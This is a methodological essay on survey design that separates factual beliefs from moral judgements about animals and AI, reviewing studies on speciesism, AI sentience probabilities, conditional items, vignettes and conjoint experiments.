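Experimental philosophers, who study ordinary people's judgements about philosophical questions, have found that concrete cases can reverse an abstract judgement even when researchers specify the facts. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. When they asked in general terms whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86% of participants said no. When they described a man in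 that universe who kills his wife and three children to be with his secretary, 72% said he was fully responsible.

In a further experiment, Nichols and Knobe kept both cases concrete and varied how shocking the offence was. In the deterministic universe, 64% of respondents held a rapist fully responsible, but only 23% said the same of a tax cheat. Strong emotion therefore seems to matter more than concreteness itself. Adding a beaten elephant to a survey question about circuses changes the respondent's emotions as well as the level of detail. Philosophers disagree about whether the emotion distorts people's judgement or helps them notice something they had overlooked, and survey results can't settle the disagreement.

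### General concern for AI and particular rights

*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports how 1,270 online participants reacted to 11 possible rights for future AI systems and robots, before chatbots were widely available. Participants opposed most of the rights but favoured one against cruel treatment. They became more positive after reading about non-human entities that already have rights, or corrections of common misconceptions about the proposal. The levels of support are now mainly of historical interest, but the results show that someone who opposes "rights for robots" in general may still accept a particular protection.

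In more recent surveys, general principles are sometimes more popular than specific practices and sometimes less. More respondents to the 2023 AIMS survey endorsed respecting sentient AIs than supported campaigns against their exploitation, much as in the research on race. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, by contrast, specific protections were more popular than the general claim that an AI's welfare should be protected for its own sake.

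Support for a right can overstate or understate moral concern. People may support legal rights for companies without thinking that companies matter morally. Conversely, a respondent may think that a sentient AI would matter a great deal but oppose letting it vote, because its owner could make a million copies of it before an election.

Concrete items are also harder to write for AI than for animals. Most people have some idea, right or wrong, of what a circus or a farm is like, but they have much less idea of what deleting an AI system involves. Some respondents will assume that a backup exists, some that deletion resembles death, and some that it just means closing a program. The usual argument that concrete items are easier for laypeople to understand is therefore weaker for AI, and a designer may need to add a sentence explaining what the item describes.

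Abstract items have this problem too. A respondent who reads "AI deserves moral consideration" could be thinking of a video game character or an exact digital copy of a human brain. Naming the kind of AI makes the item more concrete without bringing in a disputed practice.

### Three explanations of a gap

Suppose a respondent agrees that it is wrong to let animals suffer for human gain but accepts experiments on animals. She may believe that laboratory animals hardly suffer, or that they do suffer but finding treatments for sick people matters more. Or she may hold two conflicting views. Her two answers are the same in all three cases, so the survey designer needs further questions to tell them apart.

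| Explanation | Question to add |
|---|---|
| Different facts | How much do you think the animals in these experiments suffer? |
| A competing value | If scientists could get the same results without animals, would it still be acceptable to use animals? |
| Inconsistency | You agreed with the principle but accepted the experiments. Do you see a difference, or would you change one of your answers? |

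If the respondent replies that the animals suffer a great deal, her beliefs about their suffering can't explain the gap. If she says that using animals would be unacceptable once another method gave the same results, she was probably giving weight to those results, and her principle had an exception she hadn't mentioned. If she would still accept using animals, neither explanation fits, and she can use the third question to revise an answer or offer another reason.

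Norwood and Murray's follow-up was a factual question of this kind. The answers showed that about a quarter of those who supported a slaughterhouse ban hadn't realised what it would mean for their own diet. The others had apparently understood, and since only about 5.5% of the whole sample were vegetarian or vegan, most of them must have eaten meat. They may have had a competing value, such as freedom of choice, or may never have considered whether their opinion was consistent with what they ate. Norwood and Murray didn't ask anything that would distinguish these explanations.

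None of these questions gives conclusive evidence, because someone who wants to go on accepting an experiment can persuade herself that the animals feel little. In the 2017 survey, 75.4% agreed that the animal products they bought usually came from humanely treated animals, although only 58.0% thought that most farmed animals were treated well. Some of these people may shop with care, but others probably believe this because it is convenient. Their answers to the factual question would then differ from other people's because of the inconsistency between their principles and their practices.

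The question about inconsistency carries a different risk, because people like to appear consistent. A respondent who sees her two answers side by side may invent a reason for the difference or change whichever answer is easier to change. Designers should therefore ask this question last, after all the scored questions, and shouldn't assume that a revised answer is more sincere than the original.

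### How to mix the two kinds

Including several practices reduces the influence of factual beliefs about any one of them. Suppose that each answer to a concrete item is the sum of three independent parts: the respondent's moral belief, with a variance of 1; her general belief about how much animals suffer, with a variance of 0.25; and her belief about that particular practice, also with a variance of 1. If the practice-specific beliefs are unrelated to each other, the average of *k* items has

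variance = 1 + 0.25 + 1/*k*.

The moral belief accounts for 1/2.25, or 44%, of the variance with one item, and 1/1.45, or 69%, with five items on different practices. Its share can never exceed 1/1.25, or 80%, because if a respondent thinks that animals feel very little, that belief will affect their answer to every item. Five items about circuses would raise the share less than one each about circuses, farms, laboratories, hunting and zoos, because one mistaken belief about circuses would affect all five.

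To measure moral belief, a survey designer can therefore write two or three abstract items that express the same principle in different words. She can then add one concrete item for each of several practices, with a factual question about each practice, and score the abstract and concrete items separately. A concrete item should count towards the moral score only if two people who share the moral belief but disagree about the facts would give the same answer. The plain circus item fails that test. An item on hunting for sport comes closer to passing because everybody knows that a successful hunt kills the animal, though some people also believe that hunting keeps deer from starving. If the survey has to predict a vote, a single concrete item that uses the ballot's wording and spells out the main consequences will work better than any number of abstract items.

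## Writing separate questions for facts and for values

A single word often adds a factual claim to a moral question. "Humane" implies that workers treat the animals gently, "needless" that nobody would lose anything by stopping, and "exploitation" that there is a victim. Such wording may explain an odd result in the AIMS survey. Anthis and colleagues found about 15 percentage points more agreement that AIs deserve respect when the statement specified sentient AIs, but specifying sentience made almost no difference to support for campaigns against AI exploitation. Some respondents may have assumed that anything people can exploit must be able to suffer, so "sentient" added no information for them.

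Other items make only a factual claim. One example, which Wuensch, Jenkins and Poteat scored as support for animal rights, is the claim that there are "plenty of viable alternatives" to using animals in research. Rewording cannot turn this into a moral statement, so the designer should move it to the factual part of the questionnaire and write a new moral item.

Adding a word can sometimes improve an item. *Man's best friends* (Higgs, Bipin and Cassaday, 2020) used a ten-item version of the Animal Attitude Scale that includes the statement "It is morally wrong to hunt animals just for sport". The word "just" excludes hunting to feed a family or to thin a herd, so a respondent who believes that deer would starve without hunters can still agree.

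### Asking about the facts directly

When a factual claim is removed from a moral question, respondents should be asked about it separately. Higgs and colleagues used separate questions to measure beliefs about animals' minds. They recruited 317 people through friends, family and social networks and asked them about 12 kinds of animal, from chimpanzees to fish. In their Animal Purpose Questionnaire, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with killing each animal for medical research, basic science, food, pest control and other purposes, such as hunting and fur. On a separate scale of belief in animal mind, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they thought each animal is aware, has feelings, can think, and behaves like a computer program.

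On average, people were least willing to kill the animals they credited with the most mind. Chimpanzees scored 6.27 for mind and 2.29 for support for killing, while fish scored 4.22 and 3.06. Across the 12 animals, the average mind rating accounted for 78.6% of the variation in average support. But a statistical model of differences between people, which included sex, diet, six other characteristics and beliefs about animal minds, accounted for only 31.5% of the variation in individuals' total scores. Beliefs about minds contributed 9.5 percentage points of that. The 78.6% figure therefore describes how the average respondent ranks animals, and doesn't mean that people who disagree about killing animals mostly disagree about animals' minds.

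Higgs and colleagues asked about animals' minds separately, so they could check whether men and women disagreed about the facts. Men's average support for killing animals was 3.11 and women's was 2.53, a gap of 0.58. Their average mind ratings were much closer, at 5.01 for men and 5.25 for women, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for any animal. A rough calculation from the regression suggests that the difference in mind ratings would account for about 0.06 of the 0.58 points. The rest must come from something else, such as values or factual beliefs that the researchers didn't ask about.

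Beliefs about the benefits of killing are one example. Respondents supported killing animals for basic science almost as much as for medical research, although basic science is less likely to help patients soon. They may value knowledge for its own sake or expect basic science to lead to cures eventually. A question about expected benefits would have helped separate these explanations. Higgs and colleagues also cite earlier work by Knight and others in which scientists believed research animals were at least moderately sentient but still strongly favoured using them. A scale of belief in animal mind can't explain that combination, because it doesn't measure what the scientists thought the research would achieve.

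Some of the factual items are double questions, which combine several claims but allow only one answer. This fault is common in moral items too. One factual item covers "a range of feelings and emotions", with pain, fear, contentment and maternal affection as examples. A person who thinks that frogs feel pain but no maternal affection can't answer it accurately. A designer who cares about suffering should ask about pain alone. Splitting the item into four would be more informative, but with 12 animals it would add 36 ratings.

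Researchers would also need to change the scale before using it for AI. In one item, respondents rate whether animals are "more like computer programs", responding mechanically and without awareness. A chatbot is a computer program, so a respondent could agree with that statement about a chatbot whatever she thinks it feels.

### Probabilities of AI experience

Beliefs about AI are so uncertain that a percentage is usually more informative than agreement or disagreement. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* asked for percentages in May 2024. It surveyed 825 US adults, recruited through Prolific to match the population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part, though the invitation described the topic only as AI.

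The team defined subjective experience as having a perspective of one's own on the world, which covers both perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. Some respondents gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist at each of three dates, and the others gave the years by which they thought that probability would reach certain levels. Everyone also gave the probability that such a system would never exist.

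| Median probability that an AI system with subjective experience | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| exists in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| will exist in 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| will exist in 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| will never exist | 25% | 10% |

Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. The mean probability of "never" was 37% among the public and 29% among the researchers. Both means were well above the medians because a minority thought "never" very likely. A quarter of the public put it at 70% or more.

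Both groups also rated how much various capacities contribute to deserving moral consideration, which they could do without believing that any AI has those capacities. Emotions contribute "a great deal" according to 44% of the public and 41% of the researchers. The gap was wider for intelligence (25% of the public and 14% of the researchers) and for perception and awareness (33% and 19%). The two groups therefore disagree about some values as well as some facts, which a single question about concern for AI would not have shown.

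The team told respondents that moral consideration meant "at least some" consideration, not necessarily as much as a human deserves. Without this explanation, a respondent who thinks an AI could matter a little might take the term to mean equality with humans and deny that an AI deserves it. But the explanation also makes the question less sensitive to differences in degree. In the model from the start of the report, someone with a *w* of 0.01 and someone with a *w* of 0.9 could both say that a sentient AI deserves at least some consideration. To tell them apart, a designer has to ask how much the AI's suffering would count compared with equal suffering in a human.

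Respondents also stated how confident they would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before they thought it deserved some consideration. The median was 67% for the public and 65% for the researchers. Under the simple model *p* × *w*, even a small probability produces some concern, whereas someone with a threshold of 67% has none below that level of confidence. The answers don't prove that people reason in thresholds, because the question required everyone to name one, but they give survey designers another belief to record. Two people can agree on the probability that an AI is sentient and on what a sentient AI would deserve, yet disagree about how to act when they are unsure.

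### Making the moral question conditional

In a conditional question, respondents make a moral judgement assuming that some fact is true. Someone who doubts that AI will ever feel anything can still say whether its suffering would matter if it could suffer. A survey designer who asks both a factual and a conditional question can record *p* and *w* separately instead of guessing them from one answer.

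In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, respondents rated whether society should protect the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience for their own sake, and did the same for systems without it. Among the public, 43% agreed for systems with subjective experience and 22% for systems without it. Among the AI researchers, the figures were 46% and 12%. Since the same people answered both items, the differences of 21 and 34 percentage points indicate how much the supposed presence of subjective experience changed their judgements. With only the first item, the team couldn't have known how many of those who agreed would have said the same about any AI.

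The answers about other groups show why "for their own sake" may not be enough to identify beliefs about moral status. About 49% of the public agreed that society should protect the welfare of business corporations for their own sake, more than agreed for AI with subjective experience. Presumably few of them thought that corporations feel anything. The team had defined protecting a group's welfare as protecting its "rights, interests, and/or well-being", which made this another double question. A respondent who thinks companies should have property rights could agree for that reason alone. The 22% who would protect AI without subjective experience may also have been thinking of something other than moral status.

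Anthis and colleagues put the condition into an adjective, "sentient", instead of an "if" clause. In the main waves of their AIMS survey, 1,232 US adults in late 2021 and 1,169 in spring 2023 rated the statement "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs". In 2021, 37.2% agreed, and in 2023, 38% did. A respondent who is certain that robots can't be sentient may be unsure whether to treat sentient robots as a supposition or to disagree because she takes the statement to imply that they exist. The wording "If a robot could feel pain" makes the supposition clearer.

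Granting legal rights is also a policy, and support for it was far lower than agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect. As with bans on farming practices, the designer needs a moral question that doesn't mention a policy, followed by a question about the policy if it is of interest.

Support for a ban is even harder to interpret. In 2023, 69% of AIMS respondents supported banning sentient AI. Some may have wanted to prevent AI from suffering, and others to protect people from AI. The second motive was probably common, since 63% also supported banning AI that is smarter than humans. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 59% of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. A researcher who counted support for a ban as moral concern for AI would give high scores to people who only fear it. She could instead ask whether governments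 should still ban a sentient AI that could never harm anyone.

Measured support for a ban also varies a lot between surveys. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, only 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. The rest took neither side or said they didn't know. Among those who took a side, support was about 43%, so the neutral options can't explain the whole difference from 69%. Asking about "subjective experience" rather than "sentient" AI may have contributed, and so may using a Prolific sample.

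### Defining the terms in the question

Researchers and respondents often mean different things by "sentience". In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, some public respondents chose the capacities they thought sentience requires. Self-awareness was the most popular, at 83%, while 59% chose the capacity for positive or negative experiences and only 49% chose subjective experience. If a survey doesn't define "sentient AI", many respondents will picture a machine that knows it exists, and may not consider whether it can suffer.

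Definitions also affect factual answers. Before giving their full definition of subjective experience, the team asked when an AI was more likely than not to have various capacities, each described in one line. For subjective experience, 24% of the public answered "never", compared with 47% for positive or negative experiences and 52% for emotions. Later, the team asked 254 of the AI researchers about systems that can feel pain and suffering. The median probability that such systems would exist in 2100 was 40%, compared with 70% for subjective experience, even though the full definition of subjective experience mentions pleasure and pain.

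A designer therefore has to use the same term in the factual item and the conditional item. If respondents give the probability that AI will be conscious and then judge an AI that suffers, *p* is about consciousness and *w* is about suffering. Many respondents think AI is more likely to be conscious than to suffer, so multiplying the two numbers would overstate their concern. Repeating the definition also helps. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, respondents could see it again by moving the cursor over the term.

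No definition can completely separate fact from value if respondents use "sentient" partly as a mark of respect. Anthis and colleagues go further and treat sentience as a label that people use to give an entity social status, rather than a fact about it. On that view, someone who calls a chatbot sentient may already be expressing concern for it. A question about pain leaves less room for this because "pain" names a particular experience, but a respondent who wants to protect the chatbot may still say that it feels pain.

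### Keeping moral theories out of the score

People who agree that animals matter as much as humans can still disagree about medical testing on animals, because consequentialists may accept a harmful experiment that deontologists reject. Adding facts to the question, such as that the experiment would hurt 100 mice and save 1,000 patients, makes this disagreement clearer but doesn't remove it. Survey designers can instead ask respondents to compare an animal with a human, so that their views on harming one individual to help others apply equally to both.

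| Respondent | "Medical experiments on animals are wrong" | "If an animal and a person would suffer equally, it is worse to experiment on the person" |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist who gives animals and humans equal weight | Disagrees if the benefits are large | Disagrees |
| Deontologist who gives animals and humans equal weight | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Consequentialist who gives animals less weight | Disagrees | Agrees |
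| Deontologist who thinks only humans have rights | Disagrees | Agrees |

The consequentialist who values animals and humans equally gives the same answer to the first statement as the two people who value animals less. The comparison puts all four people in the correct group.

A designer could also ask the same question about animals and about humans, then subtract one answer from the other. If 7 means that an experiment is completely acceptable, the consequentialist who gives equal weight might answer 6 for both and the deontologist 1 for both, so each has a difference of 0. Unfortunately, nearly everyone is likely to answer 1 for humans, including people whose principles imply something else. The difference would then be the answer about animals minus 1, and the effect of moral theory would return. Differences are also less reliable than the scores behind them. If both scores have a reliability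 of .8 and the same variance, and they correlate at .5,

reliability of the difference = (.8 − .5) / (1 − .5) = .6.

### Four items repaired

Piazza suggested asking whether people agree that it is "more wrong for fishing companies to kill whales than to kill sharks" for food. This comparison avoids the question of whether killing animals is ever acceptable, and a vegan and a whaler could both disagree with it because they treat the two species alike. That is reasonable for measuring bias between species, but the item would be useless for measuring concern for animals.

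The item is weak because people may agree with it for reasons unrelated to species as such. A respondent may think that whales are more intelligent than sharks, suffer more or are closer to extinction. She might also point out that one large whale provides as much meat as a great many sharks, so killing whales causes fewer deaths for the same amount of food. These are all factual beliefs, and none conflicts with giving equal interests equal weight. The table gives corrected versions of this item and three others.

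| Faulty item | Hidden premise | Rewrite | What the rewrite still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are "plenty of viable alternatives" to using animals in research | A belief about alternatives reveals a moral view | Fact: "In what percentage of medical experiments on animals could scientists get equally good results without animals?" Value: "If scientists could get the results only by using animals, it would still be wrong to use them." | Respondents can estimate the percentage. The moral item measures opposition to animal research, not speciesism, since consequentialists may disagree |
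| It is more wrong to kill whales than sharks for food | The two animals don't differ in intelligence, suffering or rarity | "Suppose a whale and a shark would suffer equally and lose equally by dying, and neither species is rare. It would still be more wrong to kill the whale." | Respondents can believe this of a shark, and aren't thinking about the amount of meat |
| "It is morally wrong to use animals in laboratories" | The animals suffer, and no benefit could justify it | "An experiment would cause a rat and a person the same pain and the same lasting harm, and neither can consent. It would be worse to use the person." | Nothing else separates the two, such as the grief of the person's family |
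| "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs" | Sentient AI is possible, and the law is the right way to protect it | "If an AI could suffer, its suffering would matter for its own sake, even if no human were affected." | Respondents can suppose that an AI suffers. The answer doesn't show how much its suffering would matter |

The rewritten questions are longer and take more effort to answer. Someone in a hurry may read the sentence about the whale and the shark, skip the suppositions and answer the original question. A designer should test the wording on a few people first and ask them to explain their answers. If several say that whales are clever, the supposition hasn't worked.

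### Agreement, order and "No opinion"

Some people tend to agree with statements whatever they say. This is a particular problem when a researcher wants to compare factual and moral beliefs. Suppose that the two are unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and that every item has the pro-AI answer as "agree". If a tendency to agree adds a shared component with a variance of 0.25 to both scores,

correlation = 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = .2.

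The researcher would conclude that people who see minds in AI also care more about AI, when some people had merely agreed more often.

Surveys usually counter respondents' tendency to agree by wording half the items in the opposite direction, so that agreeing with everything gives a middling score. Higgs and colleagues did this for the mind items but not for the ratings of killing. A tendency to agree would therefore raise support for killing but largely cancel out in the mind score, which limits any false correlation between them. Reversed items can confuse people, though. On one of the mind items, a respondent who thinks a pig is aware has to disagree that it is "unaware". Asking for a percentage or offering a choice between two positions avoids both problems.

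Question order can also influence answers. A respondent who has just rated an AI's capacity for pain may take its welfare more seriously, and one who has just read "if an AI could suffer" may think suffering more likely because the survey raised the possibility. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the ratings of moral importance came after questions about AI and subjective experience, and the team thinks the topic probably affected the ratings. Layout can have a similar effect. Higgs and colleagues listed all 12 animals together for each mind item, and acknowledge that this may have encouraged people to rate the animals differently.

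Designers can ask half the sample the factual questions first and the other half the moral questions first. With 800 respondents and agreement near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the halves is about 7 percentage points, so a smaller order effect could easily go unnoticed.

The AIMS survey introduces a different kind of error by scoring "no opinion" as the midpoint of its agreement scale. A respondent who chooses it because she doesn't know whether AI can feel anything is counted as holding a moral position halfway between concern and indifference. This could affect many people, since about four in ten were unsure in late 2024 whether sentient AI exists or is even possible.

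Suppose that 100 people rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agree that harming AIs is wrong. Forty answer 6, twenty answer 2, and forty choose "No opinion" because they are unsure of the facts, although they would answer 6 if they knew that AIs could suffer. Scoring "No opinion" as 4 gives an average of 4.4. Leaving those forty people out gives 4.67. A conditional item, which asks people to assume that AIs can suffer, would give 5.2 if the other sixty kept their answers.

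Leaving them out is therefore only a partial solution, and it also favours people with settled views. It is better to offer "neither agree nor disagree" and "I don't know" as separate answers, as *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* did, and to report how many people chose each. On protecting AI with subjective experience, 20% of the public chose the neutral answer and 5% said they didn't know. Midpoint scoring would have given both groups the same score.

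### When respondents reject the supposition

A conditional item works only if respondents accept the condition while they answer. Nearly half of the public respondents in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* said that no AI would ever be more likely than not to have positive or negative experiences. Some of them can probably still imagine an AI that has such experiences, but others will answer about AI as they think it really is. If someone in the second group disagrees that an AI's suffering would matter, her answer reflects her *p*, but the designer records it as *w*.

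Designers can detect some of these cases by offering the answer "I can't imagine an AI that suffers", or by asking afterwards whether the respondent assumed that the AI could suffer. If 30 out of 100 people reject that assumption and disagree with the moral statement, while 49 of the other 70 agree with the statement, agreement is 49% overall but 70% among those who accepted the assumption.

The 70% figure may be biased because it excludes everyone who rejects the supposition. People who care little about AI may find it convenient to insist that AI can't suffer, so the exclusion could remove many of the least concerned respondents. The designer should therefore report both figures. A more detailed description of the AI may also help some people accept the supposition, which is one reason other researchers state the facts in a short story instead of an "if" clause.

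## Fixing the facts in vignettes and forced choices

A vignette is a short description of an imaginary case that respondents read before they give a judgement. Researchers can use it to stipulate facts, which means telling respondents to take them as given. Suppose everyone reads that a chimpanzee and a person can suffer equally. In the model *p* × *w*, *p* is then 1 for both, so anyone who still shows more concern for the person must be giving the chimpanzee a lower *w*. It doesn't matter what respondents believe about real chimpanzees, provided they accept the description while they answer.

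The reasoning fails if respondents don't accept the description, or if they assume that the two beings differ in some way the vignette doesn't mention, such as how long each has left to live. Both problems have occurred in experiments about animals and AI.

### Humans and chimpanzees with equal minds

People might put humans before animals because humans have more advanced minds, or simply because they are human. These explanations are hard to separate in real life because nearly every human has a more advanced mind than nearly every animal. So in *Humans first* (2022), Caviola, Schubert and colleagues invented cases that vary species and mental capacity separately.

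In their first study, 250 US adults read about scientists observing how chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans solve puzzles. Some individuals of each species had "lower mental capacity", meaning they acted mainly on impulse and had no self-awareness or complex feelings such as grief. Others had "higher mental capacity", with some language, simple plans for the future and a basic sense of right and wrong. The researchers told participants that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same mental capacities, and that all the individuals could suffer equally.

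Participants then imagined that two individuals had a lethal disease but there was medicine for only one. They rated whom they should save, from an ethical perspective, on a scale from 1 (definitely the first) to 7 (definitely the second). The midpoint, 4, meant that both choices were equally right.

| Mental capacity | Save the human | Equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lower | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
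| Both higher | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Human higher, chimpanzee lower | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Human lower, chimpanzee higher | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |

In the first two rows, more than three-quarters of participants favoured the human. If mental capacity were all that mattered to them, everyone would have chosen "equally right". Capacity did have some effect, as the average answer rose by about 0.6 points, from 2.08 when both individuals had lower capacity to 2.65 when only the chimpanzee had higher capacity. That average was still 1.35 points on the human side of neutral.

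Participants also gave mental capacity more weight in animals than in humans. When choosing between two chimpanzees, 48.0% favoured the one with the better mind, compared with 32.4% when choosing between two humans. Caviola and colleagues point out that this difference can itself be regarded as speciesist.

A second study, of 253 people, tested whether participants would treat chimpanzees as equals if the animals' minds matched those of typical human adults. It described chimpanzees whose mental capacities scientists had raised to the human level or beyond. When the human and the chimpanzee had equal capacities, 70.0% favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had the more advanced mind, 53.3% still favoured the human, 17.8% thought either choice equally right, and 28.9% favoured the chimpanzee. The 53.3% isn't significantly different from half, so this study doesn't show that most people would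 favour a less capable human.

### What equal capacities leave open

Some philosophers think an individual's moral status depends on the capacities typical of its species. On that view, an impaired human has higher moral status than an equally capable chimpanzee because humans typically have advanced minds, so favouring the human isn't just favouring one's own species. Caviola and colleagues tested this explanation with 559 people and an invented alien species, the Atlans. One group read that Atlans typically have minds like ours, and another that they typically have minds like monkeys'. Both groups then chose between humans and individual Atlans with either basic or advanced minds.

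The typical Atlan's mind made little difference. Across the four dilemmas, 55.1% favoured the humans when typical Atlans were advanced, and 60.2% when they were basic. With fewer than 200 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 10 percentage points, so the study rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

A third group chose between humans and monkeys, and 85.3% favoured the humans, which suggests that a monkey matters less to people than an alien with the same mental capacities. In a follow-up with 249 people, participants rated the minds of typical monkeys and Atlans about equally, but thought of the monkey as much more of an animal. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may be biased against animals as such, though they call the finding exploratory. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that a highly intelligent monkey is harder to imagine than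 a highly intelligent alien.

Someone can also favour a human without thinking humans have greater moral worth, just as a mother can save her own child first without believing that other children matter less. To separate loyalty from worth, Caviola and colleagues varied who did the rescuing. They asked 214 people about rescuing either a human or a Bredlan, a member of another invented species. Both had advanced minds. When the rescuer was human, 48.1% said she should save the human. When the rescuer was an Atlan, who belonged to neither species, only 18.2% favoured the human, 10.0% favoured the Bredlan, and 71.8% thought the Atlan should flip a coin.

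*Humans first* treats loyalty to one's own species as a form of speciesism. But if speciesism is about unequal moral worth, most of the preference for the human in this case wasn't speciesist. A designer who wants to measure views about moral worth should therefore make the rescuer an outsider. The result might be different for real animals, since Bredlans have advanced minds and have never been used as food.

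"Equal capacities" also doesn't mean equal in every respect. Humans usually live longer than chimpanzees, so giving the medicine to the human might save more years of life. Participants may also have imagined a grieving family, or assumed that doctors have special duties to human patients. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, which reviews these and similar experiments, acknowledges that some other valuable human property might explain the remaining preference, but considers this unlikely, partly because people still give humans more protection when those humans can no longer suffer. That finding counts against explanations based on suffering, but it doesn't rule out concern for grieving relatives.

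### Digital humans that respondents didn't believe in

The same method gave a very different result when researchers applied it to digital minds. They recruited 400 US adults through Prolific and asked them to imagine computer simulations of human beings, with bodies and brains that work exactly as biological ones do. They told participants that these digital humans could therefore suffer, feel pleasure and have other experiences just as biological humans can. They also described chimpanzees as having the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as typical humans.

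Participants then compared each being with a typical human on scales from 0 to 100. The table gives the first ratings of digital humans from the half of the sample who later discussed them, and of chimpanzees from the other half.

| Average rating | Chimpanzees | Digital humans |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 57.2 | 76.6 |
| Capacity for suffering | 87.3 | 53.7 |
| Badness of harming one | 83.9 | 44.4 |

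Participants who accepted the description they had just read should have rated the digital humans' capacity for suffering at 100, but the average was barely half that. The standard deviation was 36.5, compared with about 29 if the answers had been spread evenly from 0 to 100, so many ratings must have been near one end or the other. Some people apparently accepted the description while others rejected it outright.

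The wording may have encouraged participants to reject the description. The researchers asked how capable of suffering participants "think" the digital humans "would be", which invites a personal opinion about whether a simulation can feel. We don't know how participants would have answered if told to assume the description was true. Still, a researcher who had asked only about harm would have seen a rating of 44.4 for a being "exactly" like a human and might have attributed it to substratism.

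The researchers concluded that doubts about sentience were probably the main reason for the low concern, rather than a bias against digital beings as such. Each extra point in the suffering ratings went with 0.65 extra points for the badness of harm, after allowing for the intelligence ratings and for which being people were rating. Each extra point for intelligence went with only 0.12.

From these figures, we can estimate how much of the gap between chimpanzees and digital humans comes from the ratings of their minds. The difference in suffering is 33.6 points, which accounts for 0.65 × 33.6 ≈ 21.8 points of harm. Digital humans scored 19.4 points higher for intelligence, which reduces this by about 2.3. The mind ratings therefore explain 19.5 of the 39.5 points, or roughly half.

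The model *p* × *w* gives a larger share. The badness of harming a digital human was 44.4/53.7 ≈ 0.83 of its rated capacity for suffering. At the same ratio, a capacity of 87.3, the rating for chimpanzees, would raise the badness of harm to about 72 and close 70% of the gap. Both calculations are rough, but in both, doubts about suffering matter a great deal and something else may matter too.

### An attempt to change people's minds

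The researchers also tried to change participants' beliefs. They randomly assigned each participant to a four-round conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, about either chimpanzees or digital humans. They had instructed the model to argue that harming such a being would be as bad as harming a typical human. Afterwards, participants saw their original ratings and could revise them.

For digital humans, the average rating for the badness of harm rose from 44.4 to 56.9, and the rating for capacity for suffering rose from 53.7 to 63.7. For chimpanzees, the rating for the badness of harm rose only from 83.9 to 87.6, though it had much less room to rise. The larger change for digital humans could mean that some participants came to accept the stipulation and changed their moral judgements accordingly.

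To check this, the researchers ran a mediation analysis, which here estimates how much of the effect came through changes in the suffering ratings. They report an indirect effect of 5.92 points for chimpanzees (95% confidence interval 3.40 to 8.50) and 0.60 for digital humans (0.04 to 1.25). These figures are hard to reconcile with the ratings and may have been swapped. The chimpanzee effect is larger than the whole 3.7-point rise in the rated badness of harming chimpanzees, and the suffering ratings changed far more for digital humans. In any case, mediation analysis assumes that nothing else changed both the suffering and the badness ratings, and a persuasive conversation could easily have changed both.

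The researchers warn about demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. Participants hear four rounds of argument for one conclusion, then see their old rating and are invited to change it, so they can easily guess which direction is expected. The researchers compared each group with the group that had discussed the other being, but this doesn't solve the problem, because each group had reason to change a different rating. They planned to question the same people again about a month later. Another test is to tell a random half of participants what the researchers expect. If both halves answer alike, demand effects are less likely to explain the results.

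### Varying several features of an AI

Researchers can describe how an AI behaves instead of stipulating that it can feel. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) did this in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, using a conjoint experiment, where participants choose between descriptions whose features vary at random. They showed 1,163 US participants 13 pairs of artificial beings and asked which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each participant saw seven of the 11 features.

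Every feature affected which AI participants chose. They were 23.7 percentage points more likely to choose an AI that acted on moral judgements "to a great extent" than one that didn't do so at all. Expressing emotions raised the likelihood by 22.1 points, having a human-like body rather than no body by 15.9, and autonomy by 10.6. Because the features varied independently, Ladak and colleagues could estimate the effect of emotional expression separately from that of a human-like body.

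Ladak and colleagues wrote "expresses emotions" rather than "feels emotions" because some people think AIs can't feel anything. Participants can accept that an AI expresses emotions whatever they believe about machine feelings, so the wording avoids the problem that digital humans caused. But it also brings back the confound, since one person may protect the expressive AI because she infers that it has feelings, and another because she likes friendly machines. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat and give the most moral concern to AIs with good intentions. The data fit that explanation, but would also fit a tendency to see more feeling in AIs that behave well.

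The choice between two AIs also doesn't show whether participants think either one matters, because someone who thinks that harming an AI is never wrong still has to choose one. The effects therefore show only which AIs people care about more, and a separate question is needed to establish whether they care at all. Ladak and colleagues asked whether harming an artificial being could ever be wrong, and used the answers to check their results.

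### When one stated fact changes other beliefs

A vignette that changes one feature may also change what respondents assume about others. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, show why this undermines experiments in political science. To test whether people are less willing to attack democracies, researchers might describe a country as "a democracy" to half their participants. But that label also affects where participants think the country is, so if they oppose an attack, the reason could be the country's supposed location rather than its form of government.

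Two versions of a vignette are information equivalent if respondents who read either version hold the same beliefs, on average, about everything the researcher didn't mean to change. For a stated feature *F* and a background belief *B*, this requires that

distribution of *B* when *F* is present = distribution of *B* when *F* is absent.

Random assignment doesn't guarantee this. It makes the two groups alike before they read the vignette, whereas the new beliefs arise from reading it.

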